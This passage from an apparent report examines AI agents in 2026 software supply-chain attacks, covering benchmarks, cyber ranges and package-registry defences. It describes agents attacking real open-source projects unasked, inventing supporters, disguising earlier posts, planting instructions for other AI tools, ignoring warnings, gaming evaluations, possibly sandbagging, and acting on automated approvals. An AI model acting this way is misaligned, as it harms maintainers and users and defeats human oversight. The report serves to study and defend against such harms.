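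When the maintainer objected, the agent created fake identities and used them to vouch for the code. It also edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. Other actions included sending malicious files to real people and planting instructions for other people's AI tools. One agent left messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

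The invented supporters resemble the complainers who pushed Lasse Collin to share control of xz Utils. Even well-resourced attackers had apparently left deceiving maintainers to people, but this agent tried it without anyone suggesting it. AISI had never seen a model do this to real people. The agent did it badly, putting forward malicious code and then trying to argue a suspicious volunteer into accepting it, whereas Jia Tan had sent useful work for over a year before asking for anything. The maintainer refused a second time, and the agent's session ran out.

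AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but considers that some of the attempts came close to succeeding and that human caution, rather than any technical barrier, stopped them. In some runs, AISI had set the task up wrongly, so it appeared to the agent to have no legitimate solution. These setup errors can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes did the same when they had everything they needed.

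### Warnings before and after the attack begins

AISI and Anthropic published follow-up studies of the GitHub case on 23 October. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic now describes the behaviour as severe overreach and dishonesty. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

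Warnings worked much better before the attack began. When researchers edited the model's notes at that stage to warn that real people might be harmed, the 83% fell to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when given explicit proof that it was dealing with real developers. This may explain why a plain statement worked in the PyPI experiments, where the researchers inserted it before the agent had published anything. Infobae reports that the model's progress notes helped convince it that its approach was already settled.

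AISI's tests gave similar results. Mythos 5 often acknowledged that it might cause harm and then went ahead, even after AISI had told it repeatedly that the targets were real people with no connection to the test. Other models also carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulated tests, although Mythos 5 was by far the worst in Anthropic's comparisons.

### Outside review

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. It was to run for eight weeks from early September, with an option to extend. AISI also planned a METR review of its own case. METR appears to have published no findings on either by early December. In August, METR (2026) reported that a first scan of its own evaluations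 found no sign that agents had hacked third parties.

For now, outsiders can check the events of the PyPI incident fairly well, because the registry's records and the 1,022-page transcript are public. They can't easily check the experiments, which require running Mythos 5, because only approved organisations have access to the model. AISI's October study is the closest to an independent test of the model's behaviour, but it concerned the attack on GitHub, and AISI was examining an incident in its own laboratory.

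## Tests under controlled conditions

Testers set the conditions, so they know how much an agent did and what help it had, which investigators often have to guess after a real attack. The evidence from tests is strongest on finding and exploiting flaws, and much weaker on winning a maintainer's trust or staying hidden.

### Finding flaws and writing exploits

The difficulty of an exploit test depends largely on what the agent has at the start. In ExploitBench, the agent receives known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, along with the official fixes, vulnerable and repaired copies of the program, and debugging tools. It has five attempts at each flaw, and the score combines what its exploits achieved. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100%.

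Some of that score may come from memory, because the flaws were public and may have appeared in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the assigned flaw, so it recalled a different known flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may also have been harder, so memory probably doesn't account for the whole drop. During this test, Astra found two zero-days it hadn't been asked to find.

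*ExploitGym* (2026), the test OpenAI's agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face, covers more kinds of software. Its tasks come from real flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, and testers can choose which of the software's defences are active. Astra scored 42.4%. An estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible, so if the score covers all the tasks, Astra solved roughly 60 to 70% of the possible ones.

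Irregular, the company that built the exercises in which Anthropic's agents attacked real organisations, has a test closer to an attacker's situation, called FrontierCyber. It uses current off-the-shelf software with no planted flaws, so the agent has to find its own way in. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. The successful attacks involved browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases.

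| Test | What the agent starts with | GPT-6 Astra's result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench | Known V8 flaws, their fixes and debugging tools | 100% |
| OpenAI's newer version | Flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge ended | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | 42.4% |
| FrontierCyber | Current software with no planted flaws | 86 of 226 challenges |

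DARPA, the US military's research agency, measured discovery separately in an older contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in software. In the final, which ended in August 2025, the seven teams together found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77%) and repaired 43, at $152 per fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. Teams had found 37% a year earlier. Planted flaws make scoring easy, but they may not resemble flaws that have survived years of review.

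OpenAI's expert-supervised assessments of Astra came closest to the work of a specialist. The company gave the model a target, its source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 further agents. Human experts checked the findings and supervised safety, but OpenAI barred them from suggesting ideas or directing the work. Astra took 29 hours to find several zero-days in a browser and combine them into an exploit that escaped the browser's protections. The investigators then noticed that the test copy lacked some of the released version's defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. On a hardened operating system, it took under 12 hours to build an exploit that gave an ordinary user higher privileges.

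Producing a working browser attack in 41 hours is fast by a human specialist's standards, but OpenAI had no human team attack the same target for comparison. OpenAI is also withholding the names of the products while the products may remain unpatched, so outsiders can't repeat the work.

These results helped make Astra the first model that OpenAI rates "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this level either by building zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone.

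Irregular agreed in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could threaten real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Neither Astra nor Sol solved any of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. Irregular's and OpenAI's results can both be right, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and OpenAI may have given its agents more resources. An attacker choosing among thousands of projects would mostly find software much less well defended than either company's hardest targets.

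Scores like these can be too high or too low. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating inflates scores unless testers catch it. AISI also found that models solve harder tasks when testers allow them more computing power, so a low limit understates their ability. A model could also hold back on purpose. Gooding quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra covertly held back, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". There is no sign that Astra did so in the hacking tests, where its scores were the highest yet.

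### The first complete attacks on a cyber range

A puzzle with one flaw doesn't show whether an agent can carry what it learns from one machine to the next. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explains that AISI started with public capture-the-flag puzzles but found them too simple, too unrealistic and poor at representing defenders' monitoring, so it began building cyber ranges to replace them.

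The Last Ones, a test run by AISI, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. Experts arranged the company's security flaws in a sequence, so a route was guaranteed to exist. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. AISI allowed each attempt 100 million tokens and found that the model's performance was still improving as token use approached that limit.

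Other models soon followed. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, while Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports three. The second article, from May, describes another model that succeeded in six of ten attempts. That model also completed Cooling Tower, an attack on an industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in three of ten attempts.

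AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete alone. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that this length had been doubling every eight months, but by February it was doubling in under five months. The strongest models released since then have improved even faster.

In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open, university-style benchmark of attacks on websites and company-like networks, agents completed "a non-trivial fraction" of the tasks. They also found flaws that the benchmark's builders hadn't included, and sometimes got past the protection on individual machines.

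### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt, as Engadget reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. The network has three separately administered parts, for office work, management and research, and its protections include encrypted internal traffic and special workstations for administrators. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that nobody deliberately planted a route through the network. Each agent started on a machine connected to the network, without any login credentials,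 and its only instruction was to take control of the research part's Windows systems.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports the run counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and adds that an unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Twelve successes in a row don't prove that a model always succeeds, since a model with a 78% chance of success on each run would do this about 5% of the time. But the change from no successes with one OpenAI model to only successes with the next is far too large to be luck.

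The models' method was also new to AISI. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the agents formed theories about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired tools. An agent could get a long way in the ranges with a planted route by recognising familiar mistakes, but Zero Energy required something like a security researcher's work, which used to be the scarcest part of an attack.

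These runs fit the third step on the scale of human involvement, where people only set the goal. They weren't end to end in this report's sense, because people chose the target and put the agent on the network, although AISI uses the phrase for its ranges. The agents also didn't publish anything or need to reach a victim through trusted software.

### The price of a completed attack

A successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra costs $168, perhaps as much as an hour of a security consultant's time. The fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The same attack cost about 60% less per run than it did with the earlier Astra model.

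These figures cover the use of the model but not the work of preparing the attack. They also hold only if every run succeeds. Cairn's criminal users succeeded in roughly one project out of ten. At that rate, runs costing $168 each would come to about $1,700 per success, which is still little compared with the value of a company's data.

Real attacks may also take more computing. Vapor Panda's planning agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens in one intrusion, some 19 times the 73.1 million in GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. The group's weaker models probably account for part of the difference, and investigators and testers may count tokens differently. A real network is also messier than a simulated one, and much of what an agent reads there is irrelevant.

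### What Zero Energy left out

The biggest omission was a person or AI watching for attacks and responding to them, although automated protection ran on the machines. Nobody would have shut the agent out after a careless step, so it could act without trying to stay hidden. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that AISI had made the same point about its April result, when triggering an alert also had no consequences for the agent.

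A median run of 15 hours would give an alert security team time to react, but real teams are often slower. Hugging Face, for example, did not cut off OpenAI's agents until the day after they became administrators on several of its clusters. A defended test range would show how much an agent has to slow down to avoid notice, and whether it can still succeed at that speed.

A mistake in the range's router also made the start easier than AISI had intended, because it let the agents reach protected internal systems without first breaking into an outer machine. Mathur quotes AISI as describing this as starting "from a position of assumed compromise". Zero Energy therefore shows much more about what the models can do inside a network than about how well they can get in. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

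Other conditions helped the agents too. One set of Windows protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud login services, which most organisations now use. It also had no real users, but that could make an attack harder because an agent on a real network can look for people's weak passwords.

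The developers' safeguards were also off. OpenAI says that with them on, Astra refuses 91.5% of disallowed requests in tests that try to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. About one in 12 such requests to Astra would therefore get through, but a 15-hour attack needs many answers, and OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers risky.

People can download open-weight models and run them without a developer's filters. AISI found in July that these models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects open models comparable to Astra to appear during 2027, but AISI notes that its comparison doesn't show whether open models will match the most recent jumps in capability.

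AISI nevertheless calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human partner could each improve performance. Many real networks are also less secure than Zero Energy. AISI had tried to keep out the weak passwords and old bugs that Cairn's users mostly exploited.

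Haigh says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But Help Net Security reports that Haigh thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of UK company networks on their own. This seems right, and the share may well be large, because although the test removed the defenders, it kept much of the locked-down configuration that ordinary companies lack.

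### Simulated maintainers

The closest thing to a controlled test of publishing malicious code and persuading people to accept it is a simulation that AISI ran before Astra's release. It followed Mythos 5's attempt in July to get malicious code into a real GitHub project. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be available by accident. There was no real connection, and other AI models generated the response to each of Astra's actions, so the projects and people it attacked were fictional.

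Punto Informatico's Italian article *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes a supply-chain attack by Astra. After reading a summary of earlier failed attempts, Astra found a piece of third-party software, wrote malicious code for it and created false identities. It first sent the project harmless contributions, then used other identities to post supportive comments. The simulated reviewer approved the malicious code. The attack broadly resembles Jia Tan's attack on xz Utils.

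Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Gooding gives a lower figure for Astra, with attacks on outside projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions left internet use open and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it. The two sources probably describe different sets of runs. Gooding mentions that AISI also studied a set chosen as more likely to provoke such behaviour, which may explain the higher figure.

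These percentages reflect both Astra's willingness to attack the software supply chain and its skill at doing so, because nobody had asked it to attack. The success rate could be much higher for an agent instructed by a criminal. The fall from 12% to 0.4% shows that a clear instruction works well on this model, but that is not reassuring if the person giving instructions wants an attack.

It is harder to judge whether the skill would carry over to real people. A model playing a maintainer may be easier or harder to fool than a person. Sign-ups were also simulated, whereas opening a real account took most of Mythos 5's effort in the PyPI incident. The one comparable attempt on a real maintainer failed. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent kept trying for 34 hours, hid its code behind a working bug fix and went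 through three versions as people objected, including a bystander who warned publicly that the code was malicious. One failure by a different model is weak evidence about Astra, which at least started with harmless contributions.

Astra often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, sometimes because it spotted mistakes in the setup. It might behave better with real targets, or the belief might just be an excuse for bad behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the July incident and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets weren't real. It recommends that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

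### Asking permission from nobody

The same simulation also tested whether the models would seek human permission. In the runs chosen to provoke trouble, Astra tried to ask for permission 81% of the time, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. An automatic reply told Astra to use its best judgement. In 27% of cases, Astra went ahead after receiving only automatic messages, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that they were probably automatic.

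An attack like this would look in the records as if a person had approved the key decision (the second step of the scale), when nobody had. Investigators who find a request and an approval in an agent's log would need to check who or what sent the approval.

### Months of patience

None of these tests measured whether an agent can spend months keeping up a false identity or staying unnoticed inside a network. Irregular's evasion tasks come closest, and the newest models had hardly improved on them. Astra succeeded at 52% of these tasks and Sol at 51%, although Astra scored 100% on Irregular's separate tasks in exploiting flaws and attacking networks. Agents' ability to hide may improve more slowly than their ability to break in, perhaps because an agent can tell immediately when an exploit fails but rarely learns whether anyone has noticed it.

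Long tests are also hard to run. Jia Tan's campaign lasted 29 months, and a model that began a test of that length would be several generations out of date by the end. Testers can shorten the process, as AISI did by letting an agent send a few harmless contributions in one session. But a volunteer has better reason to trust someone who has sent useful work for a year than someone who has sent it for an afternoon, and the simulated reviewer never had to make that distinction.

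## How malicious packages are caught

People watch the public package registries, whereas nobody in AISI's cyber ranges could respond to an intruder. Security companies can download each new version as soon as it appears. For several attacks in 2026, they and the registries have published the time of each step, sometimes to the second. Nobody has reported that agents ran the attacks on axios in March or on Microsoft's agent-framework in November, but an agent would have faced the same defences.

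### A language model reading the changes to axios

The axios attack began about two weeks before the attackers published anything malicious. Solar Designer (2026) copied parts of an account by the lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, to a security mailing list. The attackers posed as the founder of a real company and invited Saayman to a convincing imitation of its online workspace, then to a video meeting with several apparent colleagues. During the meeting, a message claimed that something on his computer was out of date. The "update" gave the attackers control of the computer and, through it, the npm account.

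At 00:21 UTC on 31 March, the attackers published a new version of axios. They had put the malicious code in a separate new package and made axios depend on it, so the code of axios itself hadn't changed. According to Huntress' timeline, the security company Socket's automatic scanner flagged the separate package about six minutes after its malicious version appeared and 16 minutes before the axios release. This didn't prevent the attack, because a security company can warn people but can't remove anything from npm.

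Joe Desimone, an engineer at the security company Elastic, had built a different kind of detector the previous Friday afternoon and was running it on a laptop. According to *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack* (Desimone, 2026), the program monitors new releases of the 15,000 most-downloaded packages on npm and PyPI. It downloads each new version and the previous one without installing them, so none of their code runs. It then lists the differences, asks a language model whether the change is malicious, and messages Desimone if the answer is yes.

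Comparing a new version of a package with the previous one makes malicious code much easier to spot. A large package contains plenty of code that could do harm, but a typical update changes little, so an odd addition stands out. In the axios attack, the only meaningful change was a new dependency that no part of the program used.

The alert came late on Monday evening, US time, and concerned the second malicious version, published at 01:00 UTC, 39 minutes after the first. Desimone assumed it was a false alarm and checked it several times. Elastic's security staff were already dealing with an infected machine and learned from the alert how the infection had started. According to eSentire's *Examining the blast radius from the axios npm supply chain compromise*, Desimone warned the public at 01:46.

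The tool had raised no false alarms all weekend. It was checking dozens of releases an hour, so it had probably seen a few thousand, enough to show that false alarms were rare. Desimone had told the model to report only changes it was highly confident about, because models otherwise flag too much. The weekend's results don't show how many attacks the tool would miss. Desimone had tuned the instructions on a real attack from that Friday, on the Python package Telnyx, and concedes that they may fit that example too closely.

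### Two hours to reach someone at npm

Detection was quicker than the response. Desimone's email to npm's security address bounced, and the reporting website returned an error. Datadog's *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) reports that Ashish Kurmi of the security company StepSecurity posted two warnings on the project's page, and that the attackers deleted both using Saayman's GitHub account. (A RAT, or remote access trojan, lets someone control a machine from afar.) A third warning stayed up. Another maintainer, DigitalBrainJS, contacted npm directly because their account had fewer rights than the stolen one and couldn't lock it out.

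Accounts say the malicious versions were removed between 03:15 and 03:40, about three hours after the first release and more than two hours after outsiders first noticed. Huntress saw the first infection 89 seconds after the release, and at least 135 of its customers' machines contacted the attackers' server. The damage could have been greater, since Datadog found bugs that stopped parts of the malware from working on Windows and in the kind of environment where many build pipelines run, and Desimone reports that the attackers' server was failing under too many requests.

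### Scanning a whole registry

Desimone could ignore most packages, but a registry can't. GitHub counts over 30,000 packages published on npm each day. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce over 300 false alarms a day for someone to review.

The best comparison of scanners, *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, tested 11 tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless packages. Precision (the share of flagged packages that were malicious) ranged from 50% to 99.9%, and recall (the share of malicious packages caught) from 44% to 98.7%. Two of the tools used the same language model, but one had recall 49 percentage points higher. The weaker tool gave the model only the code to judge, while the stronger one also gave it known malware for comparison. Harmless and malicious packages call the same functions, so the model needs something besides the code to infer what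 the code is for. Desimone's tool used the previous version of axios in a similar way.

Scanners also go out of date. One detector trained on past malware scored 87% on packages from 2021 but 39% on packages from 2023, because attackers had moved to short, plain code that resembles ordinary packages. About 80% of the malware in the study made no attempt to hide. The study attributes this to npm not requiring a scan before publication.

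False alarms seem manageable on PyPI, at least for researchers' tools. In a 37-day trial on 91,949 packages, the detector in *One Detector Fits All* (2025) found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised two false alarms a day. Computing time isn't an obstacle either. The scanner in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) needed about 34 seconds per package, so one machine could check the 700 to 800 new projects PyPI receives each day in around seven hours. PyPI removed all 219 malicious packages that this scanner reported over three months, but users had downloaded them 39,420 times. Warnings can also lag. *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (eSecurity Planet, October 2026) described eight npm packages that reached 40,000 downloads while public security notices covered only some of them.

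### Two malicious versions of agent-framework

Microsoft's agent-framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, has about 190,000 downloads a month on PyPI. On 17 November 2026 someone published a version that stole credentials. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* dates the release to 20:35 UTC. The malicious code ran whenever Python started on a machine with that version installed, even if nobody used the toolkit. The toolkit kept working normally.

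PyPI quarantined the first malicious version of Microsoft's Agent Framework Python package after 31 minutes. Two minutes later the attacker published another, which PyPI removed after about eight minutes. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* reports these times and estimates that the malicious versions were downloaded around 150 times. That estimate is only the package's average download rate multiplied by the time the versions were available. The public download counts don't list the two versions separately, according to the German magazine IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten*.

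The attacker could publish a second release because quarantine acts on a file. It stops people from installing that version but doesn't revoke whatever let the attacker publish it, such as a stolen key or control of an account. Removing the attacker requires finding out how they got in, which takes much longer than 31 minutes. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework*, none of the security companies' reports explain how the attacker got publishing rights. PyPI later quarantined the publisher as well. Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026) reports that Microsoft made some of its repositories private while it investigated. At the end of November, the company still couldn't say when the project's repository would reopen, according to the Finnish magazine ETN's *Microsoftin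 Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*.

The attacker may also keep access to the victims' systems. This malware copied stored passwords and keys and requested new credentials from cloud services. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that replacing the stored credentials isn't enough, because an attacker who can request new ones doesn't need the old ones. StepSecurity warns that replacing them also doesn't cancel credentials the cloud services have already issued. Nobody has confirmed that any of the malware's requests succeeded.

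Microsoft had been through something similar in the spring. Kurmi (2026) describes how attackers uploaded three malicious versions of its durabletask package within 35 minutes on 19 May. On 5 June, an attacker used a contributor's account that was already known to be compromised to add malicious files to the same project on GitHub. GitHub then disabled 73 Microsoft repositories. The TanStack attack also had a delayed effect, because removing the packages did not invalidate stolen credentials. SANS Internet Storm Center relays reports that credentials stolen on 11 May let the same group publish a malicious editor extension for the Nx build tool on 18 May.

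Software built with a malicious package may also be unsafe. After the axios attack, Microsoft (2026) told customers to rebuild any container images and packages that their pipelines had produced with the compromised versions.

### Quarantine and waiting periods

Quarantine interrupts the spreading stage, but only after a malicious package has been published. According to PyPI's report on the March attacks, it quarantined the malicious LiteLLM versions 2 hours 32 minutes after their upload, and they were downloaded 119,000 times in between. Other accounts give about 40 minutes, but the longer time fits the download count better, since people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, which would give only 68,000 downloads in 40 minutes. Thirteen users had reported the package. For Telnyx, three days later, PyPI used a newer system in which reports from trusted researchers trigger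 quarantine automatically. Quarantine still took 3 hours 42 minutes, over half of it after the first report. Registries can also act earlier, as RubyGems did in May by suspending sign-ups, but this also shuts out honest newcomers.

Developers can interrupt the same stage with a waiting period, by setting their tools to ignore any version younger than, say, three days. By then, someone has usually found the problem. Waiting one day would have avoided the malicious versions of axios, LiteLLM, Telnyx and agent-framework. People who dealt with these attacks, including Desimone and PyPI's security staff, tend to recommend a waiting period.

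*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) covers 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. Only 135 (9%) had adopted its waiting period for new releases by the end of April 2026, ten months after GitHub introduced it. Most of those chose seven days. Another project had mistyped the name of the setting, so its waiting period had no effect.

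Waiting to install new releases delays repairs to known flaws, so tools such as Dependabot skip the wait for security updates by default. Until July 2026, an attacker with a publishing key could have passed any age check by adding a malicious file to an old PyPI release. Seth Larson of PyPI, quoted in Willison (2026), knew of no attacker who had done this. PyPI now refuses new files for releases older than 14 days.

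Scanners such as Socket's and Desimone's read a release without waiting for anyone to install it, which reduces the risk that an attack will go unnoticed if everyone delays installing new releases. But the xz backdoor got past the people who read code, and Freund found it only by running it.

### Short-lived credentials and provenance certificates

Registries have tried to stop attackers from publishing malicious packages by making stolen credentials expire. The OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing securely on npm* explains that npm cancelled its oldest type of token in December 2025 and limited new publishing tokens to 90 days. This helps against attackers who keep stolen credentials for months, but the axios attackers needed theirs for only one evening.

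Trusted publishing uses the OIDC sign-in standard to give the pipeline a credential that lasts only for one release. According to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025), npm would then accept releases only from the pipeline the maintainer had authorised. Axios had set this up for its main series of versions, yet the attackers published a malicious version in that series by hand. Huntress found that the project's pipeline still carried an ordinary token and that npm used the token when both methods were available, so trusted publishing did not help while the token still worked.

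Trusted publishing also had a flaw, which became public in October 2026. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports research by Bloom Security showing that npm identified an authorised project by its name on GitHub rather than by the permanent number GitHub gives each repository. Names can change hands, so a new owner of an abandoned name could have passed for the original project without stealing anything. Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over ten million downloads in total. GitHub fixed the flaw on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported it. GitHub already knew about this kind of weakness, because in April it had added permanent numbers to the credentials that new projects' pipelines present to cloud services, for the same reason (GitHub, 2026).

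A provenance certificate should expose a release that didn't come from the project's usual pipeline, and it could have done so in the axios case. Datadog points out that the malicious version lacked the record of trusted publishing that the previous version had. GitHub describes such a change as a warning sign that the community investigates, but npm's installer didn't block the malicious version, which reached machines within two minutes.

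The opposite failure is a valid certificate on a malicious package, as in the TanStack and Red Hat attacks. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that npm's trusted publishing also accepted the Red Hat releases, and that the attacker never had to change the protected main version of the code. The underlying problem, according to the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland, is that trusted publishing checks who published something but not whether that person meant to.

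Staged publishing tries to check that a release is intended by requiring a maintainer to approve each version. According to npm's *Trusted publishers*, projects that set up trusted publishing after 3 September 2026 get staged publishing by default, though they can also allow direct publishing. Requiring approval would probably have stopped the TanStack release, which a maintainer triggered unknowingly, if the maintainer had checked the version awaiting approval. It is less clear that it would stop someone who already controls the maintainer's computer.

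### Internal mirrors and closed networks

Paulsen advises installing packages from an internal mirror, a company's own store of approved versions. Like a waiting period, a mirror interrupts the spread of malicious packages, but a person or a scanner decides which versions to approve. StepSecurity, which sells a service of this kind, argued after the Mythos 5 incident that screening has to happen on the installing side because registries will always accept packages from anyone.

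The protection a mirror offers depends on how well it checks packages. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found over 4,500 malicious packages that large public mirrors of PyPI had copied and kept. The store itself can also become a target, as when agents broke into OpenAI's package cache in June. Agents are also adding to the work of approving packages. According to Bloom, AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company machine, and up to 350 on a developer's.

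If the malicious code runs, a company can still limit which addresses the machine may contact. This interrupts credential theft and command-and-control, because the code can't send data out or receive orders. The axios malware had to fetch its main program from the attackers' server, and the agent-framework malware sent stolen data to a web service that few build machines need, so a short list of permitted addresses would have stopped both.

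But a build machine has to reach some outside addresses, and a list of permitted addresses can't separate theft from normal uploads when both go to the same place. Huntress' *axios npm Compromise* describes how Shai-Hulud uploaded stolen credentials to GitHub, which many pipelines depend on. OpenAI's agents similarly used the package registry as a way out.

### Minutes to detection, minutes to installation

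Researchers now detect some malicious packages within minutes of publication. *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes a malicious npm package from the software company Tensorlake that researchers detected about 11 minutes after its publication in October.

| Malicious release | First alarm | Removal or quarantine |
| --- | --- | --- |
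| axios, first version | About 40 minutes (the package it depended on: 6 minutes) | About 3 hours |
| LiteLLM | 1 hour 19 minutes | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Telnyx | 1 hour 45 minutes | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| Tensorlake | 11 minutes | Time not published |
| agent-framework, first version | Within 31 minutes | 31 minutes |
| agent-framework, second version | Within 8 minutes | About 8 minutes |

Installation is even faster. Huntress saw its first axios infection after 89 seconds, and eSentire saw its first after four minutes. Sophos' *Axios npm package compromised to deploy malware* reports widespread effects among Sophos customers by 01:00 UTC, 45 minutes before Desimone's public warning. Even agent-framework, a far less popular package, is downloaded about every 13 seconds on average. Most installations are automated, and PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever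 version was newest.

So removing a malicious release of a popular package limits the number of victims, but some people will install it before it is removed, and better scanners are unlikely to change that. The malicious LiteLLM versions were downloaded roughly 780 times a minute during the attack. At that rate, the second agent-framework release would have been downloaded over 6,000 times in the eight minutes PyPI took to remove it.

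Defenders have had more time in the next stage, between the theft of a credential and its use. This gap lasted 60 hours at Grafana Labs and a week for the Nx extension. Defenders have often wasted it by overlooking a stolen credential, and Desimone blames slow credential replacement for the spread from Trivy to LiteLLM and Telnyx. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that agents could eliminate this gap.

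An attacker can publish a malicious package in seconds but can't force anyone to install it. If a company waits a week before installing new releases, a worm gains nothing there by infecting hundreds of packages in an hour. The attacker has to stay unnoticed for longer than the wait, and in Irregular's tests the newest models had hardly improved at that skill.

Malicious packages can go unnoticed, though so far with fewer victims. Infosecurity Magazine's *DevGating PyPI Malware Hides Until it Reaches Developers* describes a campaign of eight PyPI packages, built to pass the usual automatic checks, that began on 25 September. None had more than a few hundred downloads by mid-November. On 1 December, the security company Island reported the remaining packages to the registry, and they were still there the next day.

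## How much agents change: the arguments

Few people dispute what agents did in 2026, but there is disagreement about how much it matters, because attackers had been stealing credentials, poisoning packages and breaking into companies for years without agents.

### The shortage of skilled attackers

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that many badly defended organisations have escaped serious attack because they weren't worth the effort and risk to attackers. Before AI, an attack needed a person at many of its steps, few people had the skills, and the threat of prosecution probably deterred some of those who did.

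Tailoring an attack to one system took expert teams so much time that it made sense only against valuable targets. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) argues that a worm driven by an AI model removes this limit, because the model can adapt the attack to each machine it reaches. Shai-Hulud was an ordinary script and couldn't adapt its attack in this way.

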